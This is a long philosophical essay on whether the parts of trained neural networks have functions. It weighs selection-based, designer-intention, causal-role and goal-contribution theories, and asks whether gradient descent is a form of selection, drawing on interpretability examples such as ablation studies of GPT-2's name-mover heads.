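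In pre-training, a component can persist only because it helped to predict text, but in reinforcement learning on long tasks, it can persist because it helped to produce a result many steps later. A component that formed in one stage and survived the other might have a function from each, and the two could conflict. Garson accepts such conflicts in brains. He suggests that the brain's reward system may have both an evolved function, pursuing food and sex, and a conflicting one acquired within a lifetime, pursuing cocaine.

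## The case that a network's functions come from its designers

Every stage of training happens because somebody wants something from the network. Engineers choose the loss and gather the examples, companies pay for the computers, and customers use the result to sort photographs or write software. This suggests that a network is an artefact, an object people make for a purpose, and that its parts have functions for the same reason a clock's parts do. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats AI systems as artefacts and lists designers' intentions, users' practices, causal roles and histories of selection as rival explanations of what gives an artefact its function.

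The designer view has two versions. On an intentional theory, an artefact's function is what its makers or users mean it to do. Millikan's theory places those intentions in a chain that starts with natural selection, and functions pass down the chain from each producer to its product. The two versions differ most over parts that nobody planned, which include nearly every part of a trained network.

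### What the makers mean it to do

Neander, who explained biological functions by natural selection, gave a different account of artefacts. A designer can give a tool its function at once, without the many generations that natural selection needs to give a wing its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artefacts, Neander held that it is enough for the designer to choose an object for a certain job and believe, or merely hope, that it will do that job. Even someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function. This theory also explains malfunction easily. According to *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an artefact is supposed to carry out its intended function, and it malfunctions when it fails to do so in certain circumstances.

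Suppose engineers set out to build a network that finds tumours in medical scans. On the intentional theory, finding tumours is the network's function even before training, when its weights are random and it cannot find any. The engineers would probably agree, and say that it doesn't work yet.

It can be hard to tell whose intention counts. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that the objective used in training may differ from the objective in deployment, the institution's objective and what users intend. A developer might train a language model to predict text, a company might sell it as a customer-service agent, and a customer might use it to practise Spanish. An intentional theorist must either rank these purposes or accept that the model has several functions.

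Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, require more from designers than hope. In their theory, designers develop a use plan, which is a plan for using an object to achieve some goal, and communicate it to users. The plan also needs a justification based on what the object can physically do. They call this the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution, where "evolution" means passing on the plan. Their *Produced to Use* (2009) even defines artefacts by their use plans rather than their functions.

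### The problem of the first telephone

Vermaas and Houkes argued in 2003 that the functions of artefacts cannot be explained in the same way as those of organs, by what earlier ones did, because a theory of function should allow new and unusual artefacts to have proper functions. Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, illustrates the point with the first telephone, which had the function of transmitting sound even though it was not a copy of an earlier one. A theory that requires a history of copying gives it no function.

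Some artefacts have never done what they are for. Artiga's later article, *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of amulets against the evil eye, which people go on making although no amulet has ever warded it off. An early zipper that would not close had no successful ancestors and could not itself join two edges of cloth, so it seems that only its inventor's intention could have made that its function.

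Defenders of selection reply that few inventions are as new as they look. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, points out that Thomas Edison's 1877 phonograph built on a French device from about twenty years earlier that recorded sound but could not play it back. A prototype might therefore inherit its function from its forerunners. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, give a similar account of mutations. The first folded light-sensitive patch inherited its function, detecting light, from flat patches. The fold also made it sensitive to the light's direction, but at first this was only a lucky side effect.

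This reply works better for eyes than for phonographs. Edison's machine was supposed to play sound back from the start, and the French device could not do that. For artefacts, Hundertmark and colleagues instead offer two suggestions, both of which reintroduce intentions. Designers may select the parts of a new device for what those parts will do in it, or the device may derive its function from the designer's intention, as in Millikan's account.

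The philosopher Beth Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, recommends dropping the requirement that novel artefacts have proper functions. Intentional theories also have trouble separating what a thing is for from what somebody happens to use it for. Plates are for holding food, but people also put them under potted plants, and if intentions alone create functions, it is unclear why one use should have priority. Preston uses the history of copying to decide which use is the function. She adds that people's intentions are part of that history, since people learn to want plates in societies that already have them. A drawback of her view is that a failed prototype has no function, so it cannot count as having failed at anything.

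Eaton also objects that makers can be wrong about what an artefact is for, though they are often reliable guides. Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a tool for dictation and similar tasks, and for years resisted its use for music, which soon became its function. This is good evidence that intentions at the time of invention do not permanently determine an artefact's function. Eaton's other objection, that only something like magic could transfer a maker's goals into an object, is weaker. An intentional theorist can say that a function is a relation between an object and somebody's intention, so nothing has to be transferred into the object. A selected-effect function is also a relation, between an object and its past.

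Artiga proposes a compromise in which clear cases of artefact function, such as a hammer's, involve both an intention and a history of copying for the intended effect, but either one alone is enough for a marginal case. An amulet has only the intention. A totem pole may have the function of strengthening a group's identity because people kept making totem poles for that effect, even if nobody consciously intended it. *Artifacts and organisms* rejects theories that admit both sources of function, and argues that selection makes functions objective in a way that intentions do not.

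The selection that Eaton describes also happens to networks. Developers often train several versions of a model, keep the one that tests best and copy its weights onto many servers. A circuit that helped this version score best then exists in many copies partly because of what it did. Even a philosopher who thinks functions require copying could accept this as a source of functions. But this selection does not explain why the circuit formed, and it gives no functions to a network that exists in only one copy.

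### Millikan's chameleon

Millikan has another way to give functions to new things. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been before. This shade has no history of selection, yet it seems to be for hiding the animal. (Chameleons may change colour partly to signal to each other, but Millikan's example assumes that they do it for camouflage.)

The mechanism that rearranges pigment in a chameleon's skin has a direct proper function, meaning one that it owes to its own history of copying and selection. That function is *relational*, because it is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, which Millikan calls the adaptor, the mechanism acquires the *adapted* function of producing green. The green colour has the *derived* function of hiding the chameleon.

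Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out the conditions for a derived function. A product has an effect as its derived proper function if and only if:

- its producer has two proper functions, one of which is to make such a product and the other to bring about the effect,
- the producer brings about the effect by first making the product, and
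- the producer made this product in roughly the way that it normally does.

The middle condition stops a product from inheriting all of its producer's functions. For example, blood carries both oxygen and hormones, but it does not carry one by carrying the other.

Millikan argues that conscious intentions also have proper functions, which coincide with their contents. An intention to make a can opener therefore has the function of producing something that opens cans, and the resulting device has the derived function of opening them, even if it works in a completely new way or doesn't work at all. Users' intentions give devices derived functions too. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver acquires the derived function of driving one particular screw into one particular piece of wood when a person picks it up to do that.

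Training adds a further link, because engineers who want a classifier write or borrow a training program, which then produces the weights. The table compares this case with the chameleon.

| Millikan's term | Chameleon | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function | The pigment mechanism is to produce a colour that matches the surface | The training program is to produce weights that give a low loss on the examples supplied |
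| Adaptor | A green leaf | The labelled pictures and the chosen loss |
| Adapted function | To produce green | To produce weights that suit these pictures |
| Derived function of the product | The green is to hide the animal | The weights are to make the network label pictures correctly |

The training program can get its relational function in two ways. The engineers intend it to produce good weights, which gives it a derived function. Programmers have also copied gradient descent from project to project for decades because it lowers losses, which gives the procedure a direct function. That direct function is only to lower the loss, whereas the engineers want a network that labels pictures correctly, although lowering the loss usually produces one.

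### Whether derived functions do enough

If the appeal to derived functions succeeds, there may be less need for Garson's extension of the theory to things that outlast their rivals without being copies. Garson reports that Brandon Conley argues along these lines. Conley would keep the copying requirement and give synapses derived functions, because without the requirement, rocks that outlast other rocks seem to acquire functions. Garson replies that the traditional theory has the same problem, since clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned.

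Garson also objects that Millikan's approach is roundabout, since it denies direct functions to things that are not copies and then gives them functions of a lower rank. Roloff replies that a derived function is only a more specific description of the original function. If a mechanism is for producing a colour that matches the surface, and the surface is green, then it is for producing green, and the green is for whatever the matching was for. Garson's own theory would also have derived functions if it recognised a relational one. Roloff is defending Millikan's distinctions, not attacking the extension, and does not think that this reply refutes Garson.

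A product can have a derived function without having been through selection itself. As Roloff notes, nobody has to identify a population of rivals. A philosopher who derives a weight's function from the training program can therefore leave open whether gradient descent is a form of selection.

Roloff and Garson also disagree about whether something produced in a faulty way can have a derived function. Addictive drugs release dopamine, which normally signals unexpected reward, even though there is no real reward, and this strengthens the habit of seeking the drug. Garson and Papineau argue that the habit has no derived function, because the drug has bypassed the normal mechanism of learning. Roloff replies that Millikan requires only production in *roughly* the normal way. Otherwise a false belief would not count as a belief, since the mechanisms that form beliefs do not produce false ones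 when everything goes normally. By the same reasoning, the weights would still have their functions if some pictures in the training data were mislabelled. But Millikan deliberately leaves "roughly" undefined, so it is unclear on her theory whether they would if most of the labels were wrong.

A more important limit on derived functions is that a product cannot derive a function from a producer that has none. On Garson's theory, a process of competition can create functions regardless of what started it. On Millikan's theory, the weights' functions depend on what people did earlier, either because engineers wanted this network or because programmers kept copying gradient descent.

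### A circuit that nobody planned

A clockmaker fits a gear knowing what it will do, but no engineer plans the curve detector in an image classifier. People can't believe or hope anything about a particular circuit they have never thought of. Taken strictly, Neander's condition therefore gives a function to the classifier but not to the detector.

The ICE theory seems to give the same result. Engineers usually say that artefacts have their functions because of their physical structure, and *The physical connection* (2006) argues that the theory can reproduce this view for components. But this requires somebody to know how the component's structure contributes. Tests can justify a plan for using a whole network without showing what a given circuit does in it.

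The engineers do have a broader intention, to reduce the loss by whatever means, and it might cover the detector. General intentions often extend to things the person has not thought about. If a host means to invite everyone in the building, the invitation includes a new tenant the host has never met. If a company finds a strong glue by testing thousands of mixtures and never learns which ingredient makes it stick, it still seems right to say that this ingredient is there to make the glue stick.

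The glue example supports the intentional theory less than it seems to, because the company's tests also selected that ingredient. A selectionist would reach the same conclusion without mentioning the company's intention. The designers' general intention to have "something that reduces the loss" also applies equally to every useful circuit, so it does not make one circuit *for* detecting curves and another *for* keeping track of quotation marks. To tell their functions apart, we have to look beyond the designers' intention to how each circuit helped, either during training or in the finished network.

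"By whatever means" also overstates what engineers want. A network can lower its loss by memorising individual training pictures with their labels, even when the labels are wrong. Engineers try to prevent this, for instance by stopping training when performance on new pictures gets worse. So their intention probably covers an unplanned circuit, but only if the circuit helps in a way they would accept. The intention then gives the circuit a share in the network's purpose, but no more specific function.

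A circuit might acquire a specific function later, when somebody discovers the circuit. Artiga holds that people's intentions give an object a function only if they have some control over it, but that deliberately leaving it alone can be enough control. People who let a plant grow in their garden because a neighbour is allergic to it give the plant the function of annoying the neighbour. Researchers who find a curve detector and decide to keep it would likewise give it the function of detecting curves. But it would be odd if the detector could have that function only in this way, since the researchers would naturally say that they had *discovered* what it was for, as William Harvey did with the heart.

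Millikan's version doesn't require designers to have beliefs about the circuit, since a device can have a derived function even if it works in a way that nobody expected. But it has trouble assigning a function to a particular circuit, because many different sets of weights can give the same low loss on the same pictures. The training program is therefore not supposed to produce this curve detector in the way that a chameleon's pigment mechanism is supposed to produce green on a green leaf, where only green will match.

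A defender could instead apply the theory to single steps of training. Given the network's present weights, a batch of pictures and a learning rate, gradient descent prescribes a definite change to each weight. The adaptor now includes the rest of the network, and each weight's new value has the derived function of helping to lower the loss. Many such steps build the detector. Even a circuit that nobody planned gets a function this way, but that function is still to lower the loss. As with the general intention, showing that the circuit is for detecting curves takes further work.

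### Where the designer view and the training view differ

In ordinary cases, the designer view and the training view largely agree. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) states the training view for language models, which is that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss during training. If the loss is a good measure of what the engineers want, a circuit that lowered it also served their purpose. The two views differ when the training does not match the engineers' purpose.

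| Case | Training view | Intentional version | Millikan's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curve detector helps a classifier to label pictures | It is for detecting curves, if that is how it lowered the loss | It is for helping to label pictures, if a general intention covers it | It is for helping to label pictures |
| A new classifier still has random weights | It has no function | It is for labelling pictures | It is for labelling pictures |
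| An engineer sets a weight by hand and never trains it | The weight has no function | It is for what the engineer meant it to do | It is for what the engineer meant it to do |
| A training program comes together by accident and trains a network | The network's parts have functions | They have none until somebody uses them for something | They have none until somebody uses them for something |
| An owner puts a finished network to a new use | Its functions stay the same | It gains a function | It gains a derived function |

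The last case arises whenever a company gives an existing language model a new job. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares two household products whose uses changed. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy as both its use and its development changed. People use WD-40 to lubricate things and remove rust, but there is little evidence that its maker has altered it to do these jobs better. On this comparison, language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. Supporters of both views can then say that the model has acquired a new function. If a company only writes new instructions for a finished model, the case is closer to WD-40, and only the designer view implies that the model's function has changed.

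The accidental training program matters for teleosemantics, which would be circular if the functions it relies on depended on people's thoughts. A defender of an intentional theory can accept that a network's states have content only because people's thoughts do, much as ink on paper means something only because people use it to write. But then networks can't serve as an example of how representation arises from things that do not represent. Millikan's theory avoids the circle by tracing the intentions back to natural selection, but it still makes a network's content depend on its makers. On the training view, a network could represent the world even if nobody had ever meant it to do anything.

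## The case that functions do not depend on training history

A company can release a trained model without its training data or intermediate versions. Researchers often say what a component's function is after examining only the released model. If they are right to do so, functions may not depend on how the model was trained or what its engineers wanted.

### Finding functions in a finished model

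Causal-role analysis fits this kind of research well because, as *Functional Analysis and Etiology* notes, Cummins meant it to explain what a system can do now, not why its parts are there.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, usually pick something the network can do, then interfere with its parts. In an ablation, they switch a component off, for instance by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy a component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second output changes to match the first.

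In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues applied such methods to GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers traced this ability to a set of attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a final group, which they called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers thus gave a functional analysis in Cummins's sense without mentioning training.

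When the researchers switched off the name-mover heads, the model still mostly gave the right name because other heads took over. An ablation shows what a network does without a part, which can differ from what the part contributes while the network is intact. Causal-role analysis can allow for this difference because it explains a network's behavior by how its parts' capacities combine, which a single before-and-after measurement doesn't establish.

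A selectionist can accept all these findings and treat a component's present role as evidence of what training favoured. Neander also disputed that explanations of how a system works rely on Cummins's notion of function. In *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017), she argued that biologists use two notions of function to explain how bodies and brains work: a minimal one, which covers whatever a part does, and one of normal, proper function. *A Relic of Design* (2022) recommends that biologists abandon the notion of function. Interpretability researchers could do the same and keep all their measurements, by reporting only that a head copies names and that accuracy falls without it.

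### Contributing to a goal

The parts of a system have many causal roles, and not all of them seem to be functions. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini point out that neurons both transmit signals and give off heat. Each is a causal role in some system, but only transmitting signals seems to be what neurons are for. Similarly, every weight in a neural network contributes to the network's electricity use, but that does not seem to be what the weight is for.

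Dong and Piccinini use goals to limit which effects count as functions. On their goal-contribution account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The organism need not have these goals in mind. The contribution must be regular because almost anything can help once. For example, a headache might send someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, but that doesn't make saving people from bombs a function of headaches.

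This account does not require a history of selection, which its proponents count as an advantage. Suppose a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps the bacterium survive straight away, but on the selected-effects theory it has no function until selection has favoured it. A newly invented gadget raises the same problem.

Selectionists replied on the same philosophy blog. Hundertmark and colleagues argue that most new traits are modifications of old ones and inherit their functions. If an ability did appear from nowhere, they say, it would not be supposed to do anything, and any benefit would be luck. In *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue that novelty is also a problem for the view that functions are regular contributions, because it is unclear how the first instance of a trait could have a function on that view.

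They also imagine a pneumonia pandemic that stops most lungs from supplying oxygen. Supplying oxygen would no longer be a regular contribution, so lungs would lose that function and the diseased ones would no longer count as malfunctioning. No single rate of success seems to separate functions from other benefits either. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, although at most one in 300 million does so. Heart sounds often help doctors make a diagnosis, but producing them is not a function of the heart.

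Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that a trait's function is what it does on the occasions when it contributes to the organism's goals. Sperm rarely contribute, but when they do, it is nearly always by fertilising an egg. Even during the pandemic, if lungs were to contribute, they would do so by supplying oxygen. Dong and Piccinini suggest that a contribution should be regular and important enough for natural selection to act on it. This reverses the selectionist's order of explanation, since an effect can then be selected *because* it is a function.

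In the comments, Hundertmark objected that the theory reintroduces selection. That objection has limited force, because the theory requires only that selection be possible, not that it has happened. He also asked whether any instance of a trait must actually have the effect. If none must, then a womb has the function of releasing mature eggs just because doing so would be useful. If some must, the problem of the pandemic returns. This question is harder to answer, and it shows how much a history of actual successes helps to tie a function to one organ rather than another.

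Networks do not grow or reproduce, so their parts cannot contribute to an organism's goals in the usual way. Dong and Piccinini hold that a feature of an artefact has a function if it regularly serves users' goals, even if it arose by accident. A curve detector in a photo-sorting program therefore has the function of helping to sort photos, however it was trained. But if one customer uses a language model to answer patients' questions and another uses it to write spam, the same component has a different function for each customer.

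Some systems may have goals of their own. In *Teleology*, Tugby suggests that a thermostat does, and that its metal strip has the function of gauging temperature because this contributes to the thermostat's goal. A language model that keeps editing a program until the tests pass looks goal-directed in a similar way. If it is, we could assign functions to its parts based on its present behaviour, whereas Butlin's criterion would also require us to know how it learned.

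### Doubts about selection within biology

The main attraction of the selected-effects theory is that a part's function helps to explain why the part exists. *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (Christie, Brusse and colleagues, 2021) argues that these functions often explain very little, because the theory picks out the circumstances in which a trait gave its bearers an advantage, and this is often a poor explanation of why the trait evolved.

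They return to Garson's zebras and suppose that the biting flies can evolve too. Flies might come to specialise in whichever coat is most common, so that stripes deter them only while rare. The proportion of striped zebras could then rise and fall in cycles, with stripes attracting more bites about half the time. Under the theory, the function of stripes would still be to reduce bites.

A real case is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds fight for nesting holes and usually win, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising chicks. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one. A simple model from game theory, the Hawk-Dove game, shows how such a mixture can last. Let *V* be the value of a nest, *C* the cost of losing a fight, and *p* the share of aggressive birds. Two aggressive birds each win half their fights, an aggressive bird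 always takes the nest from a peaceful one, and two peaceful birds share. The two types do equally well when

$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)\,V = (1-p)\,\frac{V}{2}$$

which gives *p* = *V*/*C*. If losing a fight costs four times what a nest is worth, a quarter of the birds will be aggressive. Selection for winning nests doesn't explain why the share settles at a quarter instead of rising to the whole population. For that, we also need to know how badly aggressive birds do against each other.

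Traits that spread risk cause a similar difficulty. Christie and colleagues compare an organism that has a relative reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad years with one that has 0.71 in both. The first has the higher average, 0.75. But output multiplies from year to year, so after one good year and one bad year the first line has shrunk to 0.5 of its original size and the second to about 0.504. The second outgrows the first over many years because of how it does in both good and bad conditions, whereas a statement of its function tends to cover only the conditions in which it had the advantage.

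They expect the problem to be worst for communication, the case that matters most to teleosemantics. A signal and the response to it are each useful only if the other occurs. Similarly, a curve detector in a network lowers the loss only if later layers use its output, and the weights that use it help only if the detector is there. Saying that the detector exists because detecting curves lowered the loss leaves out how the detector and those weights developed together.

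The paper drew eight commentaries, which Matthewson and Lean introduce in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*. In one, *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024), Shea replies that a theory of content uses selected-effect functions to identify the results that natural selection has kept stable. On this view, a function can help fix content without fully explaining why a trait is as common as it is.

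Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, replies more generally that Millikan and Neander wanted to explain why an individual has a trait, not how common the trait is, and that they needed only a partial explanation. For example, a particular red-headed finch is aggressive partly because its ancestors won nests by being aggressive. The appeal to partial explanation is fair, since few causal explanations are complete. Focusing on individuals is riskier, because it raises Sober's question again of whether selection explains why Benji the tiger is striped or only why most tigers are.

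For a single network, however, Kingsbury's question is the relevant one. We want to know why this network has a curve detector, not how common curve detectors are in a population. Training changed this network's own weights, whereas the deaths of plain tigers did not change Benji's genes.

Kingsbury also responds to John Matthewson, who argued in 2020 that selection comes in degrees although we treat functions as all or nothing. For example, selection has favoured nostril hairs, which keep out dust, far more weakly than the chloride channels in cell membranes, whose failure causes cystic fibrosis. There seems to be no natural point at which selection becomes strong enough to create a function. We could say that functions come in degrees too, but then a state would have its content only to some degree, and it is hard to know what that would mean.

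Kingsbury proposes that any amount of selection for an effect is enough to make it a function. Philosophers already accept that one trait can have several functions, and they never assumed that these were equally important. The proposal still excludes some useful accidents, such as noses holding up spectacles, because noses were not selected for that effect. But if a louder heartbeat ever gave someone's ancestor the slightest advantage, making a noise is one of the heart's functions.

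Kingsbury is willing to accept many more functions than we usually notice, on the grounds that we can ignore the trivial ones. This would cause more problems for networks. Training typically adjusts a very large number of weights at every step, so a component could have thousands of functions if every small gain that helped preserve it gives it a function. It would then nearly always be failing at one of them, and a researcher would need a further reason to treat only certain failures as important.

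García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) raise a different objection to the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work itself. Hearts had to pump blood before selection could favour the ones that pumped well, so pumping must already have been functional. Defining that earlier function by a still earlier round of selection, they argue, leads to a regress.

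Selectionists can stop the regress by denying that the first useful pumping was a function. In the comments on Dong and Piccinini's reply, Hundertmark answers a similar argument this way. Traits must have useful effects before selection can favour them, but it doesn't follow that those effects are already functions. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's own proposal would not help much with networks. They define a function by the work that an organism does, moment by moment, to maintain itself and reproduce despite the tendency to decay. A trained network does no such work, since engineers keep its hardware running and the file that stores it would last just as long if nobody used it.

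### Swampman and networks with unusual histories

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by luck, producing an atom-for-atom duplicate of him. This "Swampman" walks off and talks to Davidson's friends as Davidson would have. Like the accidental double in Millikan's discussion, it has no history that could give its parts functions. If content depends on such functions, Swampman has no beliefs about those friends. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls the case by far the scariest threat to historical theories.

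A defender of the theory can reply that nothing like Swampman will ever exist, so our reactions to it carry little weight. This reply is weaker for networks, because a trained network is a long list of numbers plus instructions for using them, and such a list can come about in many ways. On a causal-role theory, the list's origin makes no difference, because two networks with the same numbers have parts that do the same things. A goal-contribution theory gives the same result if people use the two networks for the same purposes. On a historical theory, we have to consider each origin separately.

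Nearly every model in use is a copy of the file that training produced. A byte-for-byte copy passes Millikan's test for copying, because a different number in the original would have led to a different number in the copy. Its parts therefore inherit the functions of the original's parts, even though the copy never went through training. This is a welcome result, since if copies had no functions, almost all deployed models would have none. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, and the rounded version should inherit the functions too, because its numbers still depend on the originals.

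A programmer can work out the weights of a small network by hand. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, does this automatically. It turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The parts of these networks have no functions on the training view, but they can get functions from the programmer's intentions, like any weight that an engineer sets by hand. Those intentions may be quite specific here, since each part carries out a known step of the program.

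Compiled networks are also useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers know the right answer in advance. If ablation identifies the part that the programmer wrote to count words, then researchers have found the intended function without using the network's history. This supports using causal roles as evidence of intended functions. It doesn't show that the intended function *is* a causal role, because a programmer could mistakenly write a part that is meant to count words but never counts anything.

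Researchers can find a small network that fits a set of examples without training it, by drawing random weights until one set happens to work. If each answer were a coin toss between two labels, a random network would label twenty pictures correctly about once in a million tries. The successful network resembles Swampman in that chance alone put its parts together, but it differs in that the researchers kept it and discarded the others because of how it performed.

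On Garson's theory, this might count as differential retention, provided that the discarded networks formed a population with the one the researchers kept. A part that helped the network succeed would then have a function. Sober's question about the tiger arises here too, because the researchers' choice explains why they still have this network but not why it contains a curve detector. A theorist who requires copying would assign functions only once somebody copied the file because it worked. If the researchers had kept their first draw without testing it, and it happened to label every picture correctly, the network would be a true Swampman, with no history of selection to give its parts functions.

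In distillation, engineers train a smaller "student" network to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher". Butlin's supervised mimic, which lacks its teacher's goals, is an example. The student's answers pass Millikan's test for copying, but its inner parts usually do not, because many arrangements of weights can produce the same answers. The student's curve detector therefore does not inherit a function from the teacher's, but it can get one from the student's own training, which favoured whatever brought the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

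The difference matters when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher labels every dog in snow as a wolf, and the student develops a snow detector that reproduces the error. On the training view, the detector is performing its function. On a goal-contribution account, it works against the goals of a user who wants to identify dogs. A causal-role analysis can describe how the detector produces the wrong label, but whether producing that label counts as a success depends on which capacity the researcher chose to explain.

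### A dilemma for theories of content without history

Some philosophers respond to Swampman by keeping the link between content and function but denying that functions depend on history. Hundertmark examines two such theories. In Timothy Schroeder's theory, a brain state represents prey if the system that produces the state regulates it to match the presence of prey. In Bence Nanay's theory, a state that guides action represents a cup's size if carrying information about that size would contribute to the organism's fitness.

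Both theories rely on what a system *would* do, and Hundertmark asks under what conditions. Suppose first that the conditions are those the animal is actually in. A blindfolded person's visual system would not correct a false image of a cup, so on Schroeder's theory the image would lose its content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in total darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no chance of reproducing, perhaps because it is the last of its species, would lose the representations that guide its actions, although it plainly still acts.

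The alternative is to consider what the system would do under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in water without the film, and standard conditions do not include cling film. In the same way, a blindfolded visual system can keep its disposition to correct errors. But this requires a reason to count the blindfold as non-standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer refers to a body and environment in which everything works as designed, and that in biology "design" means selection. A theory that relies on this answer depends on history again.

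The dilemma also applies to networks. Suppose a state in a self-driving car's network represents a stop sign ahead, and mud covers the camera. The state no longer changes when signs appear or disappear. If we go by the actual conditions, the state has lost its content, so it cannot be wrong about a sign. If we go by how the network would behave with a clean lens, we need a reason to treat a clean lens as standard. The obvious candidates are that the training pictures came from clean cameras and that the engineers built the system for clean cameras. Both are facts about the network's past. But for a network, unlike a brain, the reason may lie in the engineers' intentions and not in any process of selection.

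Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to base functions on what a *type* of part does, as Piccinini proposes, rather than on the dispositions of each individual part. A state behind a muddy lens could then keep its content because other states of its type respond to signs. This requires a way to sort parts into types without appealing to their history, which any non-historical theory of malfunction also needs.

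### Malfunction without a history

A purely causal-role account lets us say that a damaged network has lost an ability and trace the loss to a particular change. But on this account, an attention head that no longer copies names has changed without failing at anything, like the crushed kneecap in Garson's example.

Brandon Conley has proposed a standard for malfunction that does not depend on the past. As Dong and Piccinini report, he treats a malfunction as a failure to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. This works well when one server has a damaged copy of a model and a thousand others have sound ones. The name mover on the damaged server malfunctions because its counterparts on the other servers still copy names.

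The standard is less useful if the company sends the damaged file to every server, because the faulty heads then match all their present counterparts. We could include the older, sound copies in the comparison, but then the model's past would help determine whether its parts are working. Dong and Piccinini could instead say that copying names is still how the heads would help users, if they helped at all. Hundertmark's question about the womb applies to this answer, because we need a reason to expect these heads to copy names, rather than other heads that would be equally useful if they did it.

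It is also hard to say which systems are similar enough. Damage changes a network's weights, so a damaged copy does not have exactly the same structure as a sound one. If we allow small differences, we also include versions that engineers changed on purpose. Suppose a company protects people's privacy by editing a few weights so that its model stops repeating their names, and a faulty disk on another server happens to change the same weights by the same amounts. The name movers in both files have now stopped copying names. Most people would call the first change an update and the second a fault, but the two files are identical, so we cannot tell the update from the fault by their present state.

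## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, and nothing in it obviously corresponds to one organism leaving more offspring than another. But people who think that training creates functions tend to describe it as a kind of selection. The strictest definitions of selection exclude gradient descent, though a theory of function may not need everything those definitions require.

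*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden 2025) lists the usual requirements, which go back to Darwin: variation, inheritance and selection. Garson doesn't require inheritance when one thing simply outlasts another, but he does require the competing things to belong to the same population. The variation may also have to be undirected, as genetic mutation is.

### A single line of descent

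Inheritance is the easiest requirement for gradient descent to meet, at least by Millikan's test for copying. Suppose a training step changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.55, and would have changed it to 0.64 if the weight had started at 0.60. The new value depends on the old one, so by this test each version of the network is a slightly altered copy of the previous version.

However, each version has exactly one successor, whatever its loss, so good versions do not leave more descendants than bad ones. The computer overwrites every version, so the earlier ones did not disappear because they lacked a curve detector, even though the later ones had one and had a lower loss.

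Even Buller's weak theory, which does not require rivals, is hard to apply to gradient descent, because a low loss does not make a version of the network more likely to have a successor. It does affect how closely the successor resembles that version. The next step leaves a component's weights almost unchanged if they already suit the examples, because the slope of the loss is nearly zero, and changes them more if they suit the examples badly. So if training retains anything selectively, it retains parts of the network rather than versions of the whole, and any rivals must also be inside the network.

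### Random mutations and directed steps

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, whereas mutations do not occur because they would be useful. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein call this the crucial difference between gradient descent and natural selection, but they don't think it matters for teleosemantics. They argue that both are optimising processes that create a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

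The main definitions of function support their conclusion. Millikan's definition concerns what earlier items did and why copies of them exist, and Garson's concerns what caused a thing to last or reproduce. Neither covers how the variants first arose. Neander refers to natural selection by name, but natural selection can also act on variation that has a direction. If, for some chemical reason, zebras were more likely to have striped foals where there were many biting flies, stripes would still spread partly because they kept flies off, and keeping flies off would still be their function.

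However, directed variation can reduce the role of selection. If every new variant is an improvement, none needs to be eliminated, and whatever produces the variants explains most of the result. Plain gradient descent is like this because it applies every update it computes. This lack of rejection is therefore a more important difference from natural selection than directed variation is.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compared it with a procedure that does. They start with one network and add a small random number to every weight. If the loss does not rise, they keep the mutant. If the loss rises by an amount Δ*U*, they keep the mutant with probability

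$$e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}$$

and otherwise go back to the old network. The number *β* sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful mutations.

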